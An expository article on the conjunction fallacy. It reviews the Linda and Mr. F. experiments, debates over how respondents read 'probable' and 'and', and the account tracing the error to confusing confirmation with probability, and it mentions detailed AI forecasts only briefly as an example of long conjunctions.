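# The conjunction fallacy and detailed AI takeover scenarios: mistaking confirmation for probability

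## What is the conjunction fallacy, and how does confirmation differ from probability?

A conjunction is a claim that two or more things are all true, such as "Ann is a lawyer and plays chess". The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in detail in 1983, and it soon became a test case in a long argument over whether people are rational. In *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, Tentori and Crupi (2011) put the number of papers on the subject at about a hundred.

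Interest in the conjunction fallacy is partly practical. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) describes earlier warnings that the fallacy could distort people's estimates of nuclear reactor accidents, and that American security debates had focused on extreme scenarios at the expense of duller, more likely ones. A scenario describes a possible future as a sequence of specific events, so it is a long conjunction. Forecasts about artificial intelligence often take this form. *AI 2027*, which a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes month by month how AI systems might take control from humans. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) used the error to ask readers how much detail their favourite futurists add to their predictions.

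### The conjunction rule

Under the conjunction rule, a conjunction can never be more probable than any one of its parts. Counting is enough to prove this. Yudkowsky imagines 100,000 people who all fit one description. If 1,000 of them play jazz, then at most 1,000 can be accountants who play jazz, since each of those accountants is also a jazz player. A person drawn at random from the group is therefore at least as likely to be a jazz player as a jazz-playing accountant.

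In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). The last factor is at most 1, so the product is at most P(A), and the two are equal only when B is certain given A. This inequality holds whether or not A and B are independent, and whatever they are about. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, list several rivals to the standard theory of probability in which it also holds, including belief functions and possibility theory.

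### Linda and Mr. F

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem describes a fictional woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Respondents ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". Feminism is the added conjunct, the detail that turns the first statement into a conjunction.

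Among undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", as did 90% of graduate and medical students who had taken at least one statistics course and 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced ones. Tversky and Kahneman had expected people who saw both statements to notice that every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. When they gave only those two statements to 142 new undergraduates, 85% still chose the conjunction. When they removed the sketch and described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

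The Mr. F. problem has no sketch. Mr. F. is picked by chance from a health survey of a representative sample of adult men in British Columbia. Is it more probable that he has had one or more heart attacks, or that he has had one or more heart attacks and is over 55? Of 115 students, 58% chose the longer statement. (*What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a review chapter by Katya Tentori, gives 80–90% for both problems, which is too high for this one.) Tversky and Kahneman then changed the longer statement to say that Mr. F. has had one or more heart attacks and that Mr. G., an unrelated man also picked by chance from the survey, is over 55. The error rate fell to 29%. Mr. G. is as likely to be over 55 as Mr. F. was, so the added detail was just as probable as before, but it was no longer connected with the heart attacks.

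Tversky and Kahneman explained the Linda answers by representativeness, the degree to which a case matches a person's mental model of what produced it. In their account, people asked a hard question about probability judge fit instead, often without noticing. A separate group of 88 students ranked the same statements by how much Linda resembled a typical member of each class, and 85% put feminist first, feminist bank teller next and bank teller last. Across the statements, the average ranks for resemblance and for probability correlated at 0.98. The explanation needs a small extension for Mr. F., because nothing in the problem describes him. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge the pair more probable in his case because the link between age and heart attacks feels strong.

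According to Tentori's chapter, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that "representativeness" names the effect without specifying what produces the sense of fit or when the error should appear.

### Are the answers real errors?

Tversky and Kahneman call an answer a fallacy only if most of the people who give it would agree, after an explanation, that they made a substantive mistake they should have been able to avoid. Physicians' errors met this standard. Given short case histories and lists of symptoms, an average of 91% of physicians ranked an unlikely symptom paired with a typical one as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone. When the researchers confronted another group of 24 doctors with the same errors, none defended the answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. Undergraduates were less troubled, and one conceded the rule but added, "I thought you only asked for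 my opinion."

Other researchers have doubted that respondents were answering the question the experimenters meant to ask. The respondents and experimenters might have misunderstood each other in three places.

Jonathan Adler and others suggested that people read "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist", because it is odd to be asked to compare a class with a part of itself. People who read it this way commit no error by rating the conjunction higher, since a woman like Linda could well be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a non-feminist one. Tversky and Kahneman tried to block this reading by changing the statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she takes part in the feminist movement. Of 75 students, 57% still rated the conjunction higher, and only 16% rated it lower. However, "whether or not" may itself have hinted that Linda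 leaned mildly towards feminism.

A cleaner remedy is to list the exclusive reading as a separate option, so that nobody has a reason to read it into the short statement. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004), in *The conjunction fallacy*, asked which group would be largest among 100 randomly chosen Scandinavians, offering a choice of those with blond hair, those with blond hair and blue eyes, or those with blond hair but not blue eyes. According to Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, 46% chose blond hair and blue eyes. That is well below the rates for Linda, so the exclusive reading probably did inflate the early figures, but many people still made the error despite wording designed to prevent it.

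**"Probable" as "plausible".** In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean credible, or well supported by what one knows. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued that the Linda problem leads people to such meanings because listeners assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason, and the sketch of Linda is irrelevant to the comparison if "probable" is read mathematically. They gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule, and then asked the students to rephrase "probability" for someone with weak German. Only 7 of the 39 paraphrases (18%) were mathematical, and "possibility" was the most common. In another experiment, they first asked how good an example Linda was of a bank teller, a feminist and a feminist bank teller, which gave the sketch a use before the question about probability. Violations fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who were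 thinking aloud.

These drops are large, but a change in the meaning of a word is only one possible cause. Tversky and Kahneman had produced a similar drop with a problem that did not use the word. They asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher figure for the second question. When Tversky and Kahneman also asked what percentage of the men were over 55, the error rate fell to 31%. An extra question can evidently make people reconsider a problem without redefining anything in it.

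Bets are a more direct test, because people who want the money have reason to back the likelier event, however they interpret the word "probable". When 60 students were asked which statement about Linda they would bet on for an imaginary $10, 56% chose the conjunction. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a test with real money, using a die with four green faces (G) and two red ones (R). Players chose a sequence and won $25 if it appeared somewhere in 20 rolls. Two of the options were RGRRR and GRGRRR. The longer sequence is the shorter one with a G in front, so it cannot appear unless the shorter one does too. At any given point, the chance that the next rolls produce the shorter sequence is 2 in 243, while the chance for the longer one is 4 in 729, a third less. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for cash chose the longer sequence, which has a larger share of green and so looks more like the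 die, as did 62% of those who played for imaginary money.

The die game avoids the word "probable", but interviews suggested that few players had noticed that one sequence contained the other. When 88 other students read an argument that pointed this out beside one that appealed to resemblance, 76% endorsed the first, which is valid. So players may have erred more by overlooking the structure of the problem than by defying a rule they had in mind. *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (Sides, Osherson and colleagues, 2002) used plain sentences instead, chosen to be unambiguously conjunctive, and found the fallacy as frequent when people placed bets as when they judged probability.

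People sometimes use "and" to include everyone in either group, as when a host invites "friends and colleagues". Hertwig and colleagues asked 59 people how many of 100 women like Linda were "bank tellers and active feminists", then had them shade the group they had just estimated on a diagram of two overlapping circles. Fourteen of them (24%) shaded both circles completely, and their average estimate was 59 women. The 45 who shaded only the overlap gave an average of about 10, which did not differ significantly from the 7 that a separate group gave when asked only about bank tellers. In this version of the problem, the loose reading of "and" accounted for the apparent fallacy.

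The ambiguity of "and" cannot explain the original result. Hertwig and colleagues note that it does not arise when the statement is about one person: "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" does not mean that she is one or the other. A tennis study by Tversky and Kahneman also counts against this explanation. In 1980 they asked 93 people about Björn Borg's chances in the next Wimbledon final if he reached it, and 72% ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "Borg will lose the first set". They then showed other students possible set-by-set results and asked which ones fitted each statement. Almost without exception, the students read the statements logically, counting a match that Borg won after losing the first set as fitting both.

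Later experiments combined the safeguards. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson (2004), in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, let people divide money among bets on a plain claim, the claim with an added conjunct, and the claim with that conjunct denied. A note beside each conjunction explained that both events had to happen for the bet to pay. Any money on a conjunction is badly placed, because the same stake on the plain claim wins whenever the conjunction does, and in other cases too. By that strict standard, the average rate of violations was 76%. Hertwig and colleagues object that the experiments had no comparison group without the note, and that in most of the comparisons people did not stake significantly more on the conjunction than on the plain claim. Tentori and Crupi then ran two new experiments with the procedure that Hertwig and colleagues had used to check how people read "and", and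 their results contradicted the earlier ones.

The critics are partly right. Misreadings inflated the first error rates, and training helps when the format is transparent. Among 64 graduate students with several statistics courses who rated the two Linda statements on a scale, only 36% erred. But no control has eliminated the error in all cases, and Tentori's chapter concludes that with careful wording and a suitable problem it can still affect more than half of judgments. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020) also found it in preregistered experiments on how people expect physical scenes to unfold, a task very different from judging personality sketches. Tversky and Kahneman built their problems to provoke the error and warned against using their percentages to estimate how common it is in daily life.

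### Probability and confirmation

Given evidence such as Linda's sketch, we can ask two different questions about a claim. One is how probable the claim is now, and the other is how much the evidence has raised its probability. A claim's prior probability is its probability before a person takes a piece of evidence into account, and its posterior probability is its probability afterwards.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished two senses of "confirm" in the 1962 edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*. Evidence confirms a claim in the absolute sense when the claim's posterior probability is high, say above one half, and in the incremental sense when the posterior is higher than the prior, even if both are low. In work on the conjunction fallacy, "confirmation" without an adjective generally has the incremental sense, and it is negative when the evidence lowers the claim's probability.

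An example in Tentori's chapter shows how probability and confirmation can differ. O. has a degree in violin performance. Most participants judged that the degree gave more support to O. giving music lessons than to O. owning an umbrella. They also judged that O. was more likely to own an umbrella, since nearly everybody has one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 200 give music lessons and 9,000 own umbrellas. Of the 100 adults in the town with a violin degree, 40 give lessons and 90 own umbrellas.

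There are several ways to measure confirmation, and three are common.

- The **difference** measure subtracts the prior from the posterior. The probability that O. gives lessons rises from 2% to 40%, a difference of 0.38.
- The **ratio** measure divides the posterior by the prior. For the lessons that gives 40/2, or 20. Evidence that changes nothing scores 1.
- The **log likelihood ratio** compares how common the evidence is when the claim is true with how common it is when the claim is false, and takes the logarithm. Of the 200 people who give lessons, 20% have the degree. Of the 9,800 who do not, about 0.6% have it. The ratio is roughly 33 and its base-10 logarithm 1.51. Evidence that changes nothing scores 0.

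The table adds two more claims about O., also with invented figures.

| Claim about O. | Prior | Posterior | Difference | Ratio | Log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives music lessons | 2% | 40% | 0.38 | 20 | 1.51 |
| Likes classical music | 50% | 90% | 0.40 | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| Owns an umbrella | 90% | 90% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Works as an accountant | 2% | 1% | −0.01 | 0.5 | −0.31 |

The degree strongly confirms that O. gives lessons, and yet O. probably does not. It is very probable that O. owns an umbrella, and the degree has nothing to do with it. The measures agree on which claims gain and which lose, but they can disagree about how much: the difference puts classical music slightly ahead of the lessons, while the other two put the lessons well ahead. The log likelihood ratio has a special place in this literature, because it is one of the two measures that best match people's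 own judgments of how strong a piece of evidence is. It also makes plain what confirmation leaves out. With probabilities written as odds,

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log likelihood ratio,

so someone who knows only the last term knows how far the claim has moved and has no idea where it started.

Real respondents also make this distinction when the question is worded to require it. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group whether it was more representative of a Hollywood actress to be divorced more than four times or to vote Democratic, and 65% chose the divorces. When a different group was asked which kind of actress was more numerous, 83% chose the Democrats. Having that many divorces is diagnostic because people believe it is much more common among actresses than among other women. This compares rates in two groups, as a likelihood ratio does, and the ratio can be high even if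 few actresses have divorced that often.

The conjunction rule does not apply to confirmation. Suppose that of 100,000 women, 5,000 are active feminists, 2,000 are bank tellers and 100 are both. Suppose also that 1,000 of the women fit the sketch of Linda, and that of these, 600 are active feminists, ten are bank tellers and six are both. Learning that a woman fits the sketch lowers the probability that she is a bank teller from 2% to 1%, but raises the probability that she is a feminist bank teller from 0.1% to 0.6%. The sketch is evidence against the plain claim and for the conjunction, even though the conjunction is still less probable. Tentori, Crupi and colleagues trace the fallacy to this difference between confirmation and probability, and in particular to how strongly the sketch confirms the added conjunct, that Linda is an active feminist.

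## Do people judge a conjunction by how well the evidence confirms it?

*Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy* (Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori, 2008) sets out conditions under which evidence confirms a conjunction more strongly than one of its parts, and argues that the classic problems meet them. On this view, people who commit the fallacy have usually judged confirmation soundly, but mistakenly use that judgment to answer a question about probability.

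### When evidence favours the conjunction

Crupi and colleagues illustrate the point with a pack of cards. Someone draws a card at random and announces that it is black. The chance that it is a picture card is 23% both before the announcement (12 in 52) and after it (6 in 26). The chance that it is a picture card and a spade doubles from about 6% (3 in 52) to about 12% (3 in 26). The announcement therefore confirms the conjunction but not the plain claim that the card is a picture card, although the plain claim is still twice as probable.

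Their theorem covers every case with this structure. Call the plain claim A, the added conjunct B and the evidence E. Suppose that

- E does not raise the probability of A, and
- if A is true, E raises the probability of B.

Then E confirms "A and B" more than it confirms A. In the card example, learning that the card is black doesn't change the probability that it is a picture card, but it raises the probability that a picture card is a spade from a quarter to a half.

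The proof is short for the difference and ratio measures. Let the probability of A be *a* before the evidence and *a′* after it, and let the probability of B given A be *b* before and *b′* after. By the multiplication rule, the probability of the conjunction goes from *ab* to *a′b′*. The two conditions become *a′* ≤ *a* and *b′* > *b*, and we can assume that none of the four numbers is zero.

On the ratio measure, the conjunction scores

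*a′b′* / *ab* = (*a′* / *a*) × (*b′* / *b*).

The plain claim scores *a′* / *a*. Since *b′* / *b* is greater than 1, the conjunction scores higher.

On the difference measure, the conjunction scores *a′b′* − *ab* and the plain claim scores *a′* − *a*. The gap between the two scores is

(*a′b′* − *ab*) − (*a′* − *a*) = *a*(1 − *b*) − *a′*(1 − *b′*).

The term *a*(1 − *b*) is the prior probability of A without B, and *a′*(1 − *b′*) is its posterior probability. Since *a′* is no larger than *a*, and 1 − *b′* is smaller than 1 − *b*, the posterior is smaller than the prior, so the gap is positive. The evidence therefore confirms the conjunction more than it confirms A alone, and the difference is exactly the probability that "A without B" has lost.

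Crupi and colleagues proved the result for six measures, and four of those cases follow from the results for the difference and ratio measures. Two of the four equal the difference measure multiplied by a positive number that depends only on the evidence, so they rank the two claims in the same order. A third expresses a rise in probability as a share of the largest possible rise, and a fall as a share of the largest possible fall. A plain claim that has not gained probability scores zero or less on this measure, so a conjunction that has gained probability scores higher. If the conjunction has lost probability, it still scores higher, by the ratio result. The fourth is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which equals the ratio measure multiplied by (1 − prior) / (1 − posterior). Both factors are larger for the conjunction.

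In another Linda example, with new invented numbers, someone who hasn't yet read the sketch gives a 5% chance that a woman of 31 is a bank teller, and a 10% chance that she is an active feminist if she is a bank teller. Reading the sketch lowers the first estimate to 2% and raises the second to 60%.

| Claim about Linda | Before | After | Difference | Ratio | Log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
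| Bank teller | 5% | 2% | −0.030 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| Feminist bank teller | 0.5% | 1.2% | +0.007 | 2.4 | +0.38 |
| Bank teller, not a feminist | 4.5% | 0.8% | −0.037 | 0.18 | −0.77 |

Among 1,000 women who fit the sketch, then, 20 are bank tellers and 12 of those are feminists. The conjunction must be less probable than the plain claim, since only some of the bank tellers are feminists, but all three measures of confirmation rank it higher.

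The theorem holds even if the conjunction becomes less probable. If the sketch had raised *b* from 10% to only 20%, the probability of "feminist bank teller" would have fallen from 0.5% to 0.4%, a loss of one fifth, while "bank teller" would have lost three fifths. The conjunction becomes more probable only if *b* grows by a larger factor than *a* shrinks. In the table, *b* grows sixfold and *a* shrinks by a factor of 2.5.

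Without the condition on the plain claim, the measures can disagree. Suppose other evidence raised the probability of "bank teller" from 5% to 50% and of "feminist, if a bank teller" from 10% to 12%. The probability of the conjunction would rise from 0.5% to 6%. The conjunction would then score higher on the ratio measure (12 to 10), but the plain claim would score much higher on the difference measure (0.45 to 0.055). In some problems that produce the fallacy, the evidence does raise the probability of the plain claim. For example, being Scandinavian makes both blond hair and blue eyes more likely, and almost half of the people who saw that problem still chose the conjunction. The theorem doesn't cover such problems, so anyone who wants to explain these answers by confirmation has to say which measure people use.

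### From the theorem to the error

Crupi and colleagues observe that in problems like Linda's, the description counts against the plain claim or is irrelevant to it, but supports the added conjunct even for someone who already accepts the plain claim. The plain claim and the added conjunct are also at most mildly at odds with each other. Since a theorem about probabilities can't show how people think, Crupi and colleagues add the empirical claim that people notice that the description favours the conjunction, and that this guides their answers about probability.

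Crupi and colleagues think that respondents understand the question, try to answer it, and make a real mistake, whereas another objection holds that respondents take "probable" to mean "plausible". They also reject the reasoning of theorists who identify a quantity that is highest for the conjunction and conclude, without further argument, that people were right to report it. Those theorists would also need to show that people asked about probability have good reason to answer about something else.

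Sides and colleagues suggested in 2002 that people answer with a kind of support, which they identified with the ratio measure. Two older findings also suggest this, and neither involves the word "and". Russo (2010) describes both in *Sulle determinanti della fallacia della congiunzione*, a doctoral thesis that Tentori supervised. In 1990, Daniel Osherson and colleagues told people that robins have an ulnar artery. Most thought this was a better reason to believe that birds have one than to believe that ostriches have one, and people also rated the claim about birds as more probable. The claim about birds cannot be more probable, because if birds in general have the artery, then ostriches do too. But on Crupi and colleagues' analysis, the fact about robins confirms the claim about birds more strongly.

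David Lagnado and David Shanks (2002) trained people to link symptoms with diagnoses. Some diagnoses were special cases of others, such as a particular strain of flu. When a symptom predicted the strain better than flu in general, people rated the strain as more probable than flu. Lagnado and Shanks suggested that the same confusion might explain the Linda answers, but they did not test the idea on conjunctions.

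The proposal also fits some cases in which the fallacy becomes less common. Almost everyone followed the conjunction rule when Tversky and Kahneman cut Linda's description down to her age, which supports neither claim. They also found far fewer errors when the two halves of a conjunction clashed, as in "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby", where Bill had been described as unimaginative and weak in the humanities. Crupi and colleagues knew of these results before they made their proposal, so the results are weak evidence for it. Later researchers tested the proposal's conditions directly, and *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (2012) reports three such experiments.

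The Mr. F. problem is harder to explain this way. Learning that he came from a survey of adult men does not change the probability that he has had a heart attack, or that he has had one and is over 55, so both claims score zero. Russo writes that the conjunction still scores higher because heart attacks and age support each other, but this does not follow, since evidence that is irrelevant to both claims cannot favour either. In this problem, the plain claim, rather than the evidence, confirms the added conjunct, because a man who has had a heart attack is more likely than other men to be over 55. To cover Mr. F., the theory needs the further assumption that people respond to support for the added conjunct wherever it comes from. That assumption is reasonable, but it does not follow from the 2008 theorem.

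A more serious difficulty with both kinds of problem is that the added conjunct is both well supported and probable. This is true of Linda's being a feminist, given her sketch, and of Mr. F.'s being over 55, given his heart attack. Replacing Mr. F.'s age with Mr. G.'s removed the support, but it also made the added conjunct less probable for anyone who took the heart attack as given. The classic experiments therefore cannot show whether people's judgments depend on support or probability.

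### Separating confirmation from probability

Several rival theories hold that the error depends on the probability of the added conjunct. In the simplest, people average the probabilities of the two conjuncts. Someone who gives "bank teller" 2% and "feminist" 60% might then give the conjunction 31%. If "feminist" were 90%, the average would be 46%, and the error would be larger.

Fintan Costello's random-error theory (2009) assumes that people combine probabilities correctly but that each estimate contains some noise. If the true probabilities are 2% for "bank teller" and 1.9% for the conjunction, a small error can reverse their order, whereas a conjunction at 0.1% would require a larger one. The two probabilities are close when the added detail is nearly certain given the plain claim, so this theory also implies that the fallacy should be most common with very probable details.

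*What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* names two more theories with the same implication. Under "signed summation", people count likely events as positive and unlikely ones as negative, then add them up. Under Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's source-reliability theory, people treat a statement as a report from someone who may be unreliable, and a likely detail makes the reporter seem more trustworthy.

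Tentori, Crupi and Russo set out to test all of these against the confirmation account in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy* (2013). They looked for pairs of details in which one was better supported and the other was at least as probable. In the violinist problem, people read that O. has a degree in violin performance, and chose the most probable of three claims:

- O. is an expert mountaineer.
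- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

The first option is the only correct choice, because each of the others adds a detail to it. People who err should pick the umbrella if they are drawn to a probable detail, and the lessons if they are drawn to one that the evidence supports well. Of the people who erred, 83% picked the lessons and 17% the umbrella.

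The Swiss problem gave no description of M., so only the claim that M. is Swiss could support the added detail. People chose between "M. is Swiss", "M. is Swiss and can ski" and "M. is Swiss and has a driving licence". Most respondents thought that being Swiss supported skiing more than it supported having a licence, but that a Swiss person was more likely to have a licence than to ski. The skiing option accounted for 79% of the errors and the licence option for 21%.

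These answers break the conjunction rule and also favor the less probable of the two conjunctions. Both longer statements say that O. is a mountaineer, so which one is more probable depends on which added detail is more probable for a mountaineer who plays the violin. A person who thinks the detail about umbrellas is more probable than the one about music lessons, but still picks the lessons, has chosen the least probable of the three options.

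The published paper contains four studies, and Russo's thesis describes four experiments on the same plan, with 177, 240, 200 and 63 participants from universities in Trento and Milan. In the first three experiments, different people chose among the conjunctions, estimated probabilities and rated confirmation, so nobody's ratings could influence their choices. To measure probability, Russo asked people to imagine 100 violin graduates who were expert mountaineers and say how many gave lessons. To measure confirmation, Russo showed people a claim about an expert mountaineer, told them the mountaineer had a violin degree, and asked how far this strengthened or weakened the claim on a scale from −10 to +10.

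Russo acknowledges a weakness in the experiment with 177 people. One problem described an American man and asked whether he was more likely to speak fluent Italian, to speak fluent Italian and be obese, or to speak fluent Italian and not be obese. Of the 47 people who erred, 36 chose the option in which he was obese. In the other groups, 52 of 59 people thought being American strengthened the claim that he was obese, but barely a majority, 31 of 59, thought he was probably not obese. The less supported option also contained a "not", and people tend to find negative statements harder to process. The next two experiments dropped the negations and replaced yes-or-no ratings with numbers.

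Their seven problems appear below. "Supported" is the detail that people rated as better confirmed, and "other" is its competitor.

| Source of the support | People who erred | Errors choosing the supported detail | Mean probability, supported / other | Mean confirmation, supported / other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 24 of 30 | 20 | 35% / 67% | 5.6 / −0.1 |
| Description | 22 of 30 | 17 | 16% / 13% | 3.9 / −0.3 |
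| Description | 18 of 30 | 16 | 19% / 25% | 2.5 / −4.1 |
| Description | 22 of 30 | 19 | 68% / 83% | 4.7 / −0.5 |
| Plain claim | 23 of 40 | 21 | 66% / 59% | 3.3 / −0.2 |
| Plain claim | 22 of 40 | 17 | 77% / 78% | 2.4 / 0.2 |
| Plain claim | 19 of 40 | 15 | 76% / 75% | 3.1 / −0.3 |

The top row has the same split as the violinist problem, 20 errors to 4. In that problem and the fourth, people thought the supported detail significantly less probable than the other, yet 39 of the 46 errors went to it. In the remaining five, the two details did not differ significantly in probability, so the rival theories imply an even split, but 86 of the 104 errors went to the supported detail.

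Group averages don't show whether the people who chose the supported detail would also have called it more probable. In Russo's last experiment, the same 63 students therefore did all three tasks. In one problem, they judged whether a person was more likely to be Swedish, Swedish with blond hair, or Swedish and the owner of a toothbrush. The students made 91 errors over three problems. Based on each student's own ratings, 49 of the errors fitted only the confirmation account, 22 only a theory based on probability, and 20 both.

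This is the most demanding of the four tests, and its result is the least lopsided. Where the theories disagreed, confirmation predicted about twice as many errors as probability did. That is good evidence that confirmation matters, but in 22 errors the students favored details they thought were more probable and less well supported. If confirmation were the only cause, these errors would have to be noise.

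The unsupported details are also rather strange, because people wouldn't normally mention umbrellas, toothbrushes or driving licences when describing a mountaineer, a Swede or a Swiss person. Some participants may have avoided these details because they seemed pointless. "Not obese" is less odd, and people also chose it less often, but that problem had its own flaw. So the experiments are stronger evidence against the rival theories than against the view that people favour whatever seems relevant.

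### What makes a description "representative"?

This comparison leaves out Tversky and Kahneman's own theory, that people judge by representativeness. It makes the same prediction as confirmation here, because giving music lessons is more typical of a violinist than owning an umbrella is. The objection to representativeness was that nobody had defined it precisely. Tentori and Crupi (2009), in *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, add that it fits poorly with problems about forecasts and prognoses.

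Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths supplied a definition in 2001. In their proposal, evidence *e* is representative of a hypothesis *h* to the degree

log [P(*e* given *h*) / P(*e* given not-*h*)].

This is the log likelihood ratio, one of the six measures in the 2008 theorem. In the invented Linda example, the sketch is 2.4 times as common among feminist bank tellers as among all other women, and 0.39 times as common among bank tellers as among all other women. So the sketch is representative of feminist bank tellers and unrepresentative of bank tellers, and someone could check the size of each effect.

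The definition also explains why a conjunction can match the evidence strikingly well and still be improbable. It leaves out the prior probability, which the conjunction's extra detail lowers.

Judging by confirmation would also explain the resemblance rankings that Tversky and Kahneman collected, in which "feminist bank teller" came between "feminist" and "bank teller". Atkinson, Peijnenburg and Kuipers (2009), in *How to Confirm the Conjunction of Disconfirmed Hypotheses*, point out that in problems like Linda's, the evidence confirms the conjunction more than one of its parts and less than the other. The description of Linda strongly supports "feminist", and adding "bank teller" reduces that support but doesn't eliminate it.

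Tentori's chapter therefore presents the confirmation account as a precise and more general version of representativeness, and Russo agrees that the two are not in competition. The 2013 experiments favour the two together over averaging and random error, but they give no reason to prefer confirmation to a well-defined notion of resemblance. The main advantage of the confirmation account is that its formula lets researchers predict which details should produce the fallacy. They can also apply it to Mr. F., who is not described, so there is nothing for a detail to resemble.

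### Two diseases and one blood test

Evidence can count against both parts of a conjunction but in favour of the whole, as in a 2018 study described in Tentori's chapter. Crupi and colleagues gave 82 experienced internists a short case history of a 50-year-old man from northern Italy who has chronic anaemia and red blood cells of normal average size. The doctors ranked five possibilities by probability, including thalassaemia trait (an inherited blood condition), alcoholism, and the two together.

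Thalassaemia trait typically makes red cells small and alcoholism typically makes them large, so normal-sized cells are evidence against each. But a patient with both could have normal-sized cells, because the two effects offset each other.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that of 1,000 anaemic patients, 40 have both thalassaemia trait and alcoholism, 160 have only thalassaemia trait, 160 have only alcoholism, and 640 have neither. Normal-sized cells turn up in 32 of the 40 with both, 8 of the 160 with only thalassaemia trait, 16 of the 160 with only alcoholism, and 256 of the 640 with neither.

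| Condition | Among all 1,000 patients | Among the 312 with normal-sized cells |
|---|---|---|
| Thalassaemia trait | 20% | 12.8% |
| Alcoholism | 20% | 15.4% |
| Both | 4% | 10.3% |

The test result lowers the probability of each condition but more than doubles the probability of the pair, which is still the least probable of the three.

Sixty-eight per cent of the doctors ranked the pair above thalassaemia trait, 60% ranked it above alcoholism, and 49% ranked it above both, which is a double conjunction fallacy. The five options included each condition without the other, so the doctors had little reason to read "alcoholism" as "alcoholism alone".

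Averaging cannot produce a double fallacy, because the average of two numbers is never higher than both. The 2008 theorem can explain one if we apply it twice, taking each condition in turn as the plain claim. In the invented example, normal-sized cells make thalassaemia trait less likely, but in a patient with the trait they raise the chance of alcoholism from 20% to 80%. The same holds with the conditions swapped. Atkinson and colleagues had worked out the mathematics of such cases nine years earlier, and also found a simpler way for a double fallacy to arise. If the evidence guarantees that two claims are either both true or both false, it confirms the conjunction at least as much as it confirms either claim, on all ten measures they examined. They suggested the example of a child with measles, and expected many people to think the child was more likely to have a fever and red spots than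 to have a fever.

The internists' answers are impressive because the doctors were judging a problem from their own field and their error rested on sound medical knowledge. But the result comes from one case history. The pair of diseases also best explains the blood test, and doctors learn to look for a diagnosis that explains all the findings, so some may have ranked the options by how well they explained the result. Explanation and confirmation favor the same answer here, but Tentori's chapter distinguishes them because an extra, unrelated finding leaves the confirmation of a diagnosis unchanged while making that diagnosis a poorer explanation of the findings as a whole.

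### Are people better at judging confirmation?

If people use confirmation as a stand-in for probability, they ought to be reasonably good at judging it. In 2016, Tentori, Nick Chater and Crupi compared how well people judge confirmation and probability. As Tentori's chapter recounts, they began by asking 200 students at University College London, half of them women, dozens of questions about themselves, such as whether they had a driving licence, could ski, liked cigars or had freckles. The answers gave the true proportion of male and female students with each trait, which let the researchers calculate how much learning a student's sex should change the probability that the student has the trait.

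They then built 56 items by pairing "X is a male student" and "X is a female student" with 28 traits. They selected the traits so that high and low probabilities each occurred equally often with positive, neutral and negative confirmation. For every item, a new group of students from the same university judged how probable the trait was and how much X's sex affected its credibility. The same students repeated all the judgments seven to ten days later.

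Participants' judgments of confirmation were more accurate than their judgments of probability, and more stable from one session to the next. The confirmation judgments also predicted the direction of the errors in the probability judgments. This last finding is the most useful for the theory because it involves no conjunctions. It suggests that people's sense of how strongly evidence supports a claim influences their probability estimates quite generally, and that the conjunction fallacy is one visible example of this influence.

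Relying on confirmation is often harmless. A physician who diagnoses a disease because symptoms and test results strongly support it will usually be right. But relying on confirmation fails when the claim was very improbable to begin with. A positive test for a rare disease can be strong evidence even though the patient is probably still healthy. People who overlook this commit base-rate neglect, which Tentori's chapter also attributes to relying on confirmation. A detailed conjunction can also be improbable to begin with, because each added detail lowers its prior probability unless that detail is certain given the rest.

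## What counts against the confirmation account?

If perceived confirmation drives the conjunction fallacy, people should err often when the evidence supports the added conjunct and rarely when it does not. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach tested this prediction in the three experiments of *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (2012). In the first, meeting the conditions of the 2008 theorem seemed to make errors more likely, but people also erred on problems that did not meet them. In the other two, people tended not to err on some problems that met all the conditions. Schupbach concluded that such conditions are at best weak causes of the fallacy.

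The theorem gives conditions under which evidence must favour a conjunction, but evidence can also favour one when those conditions aren't met, so errors outside them are easier for the confirmation account to explain. A 1991 experiment by the psychologists Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen is harder to explain, because respondents often committed the fallacy when judging imaginary aliens on other planets. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts cite the experiment in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) as evidence against representativeness, since nobody has a mental model of a typical alien. Confirmation doesn't easily explain the result either, unless something in the questions made one alien trait seem to support another.

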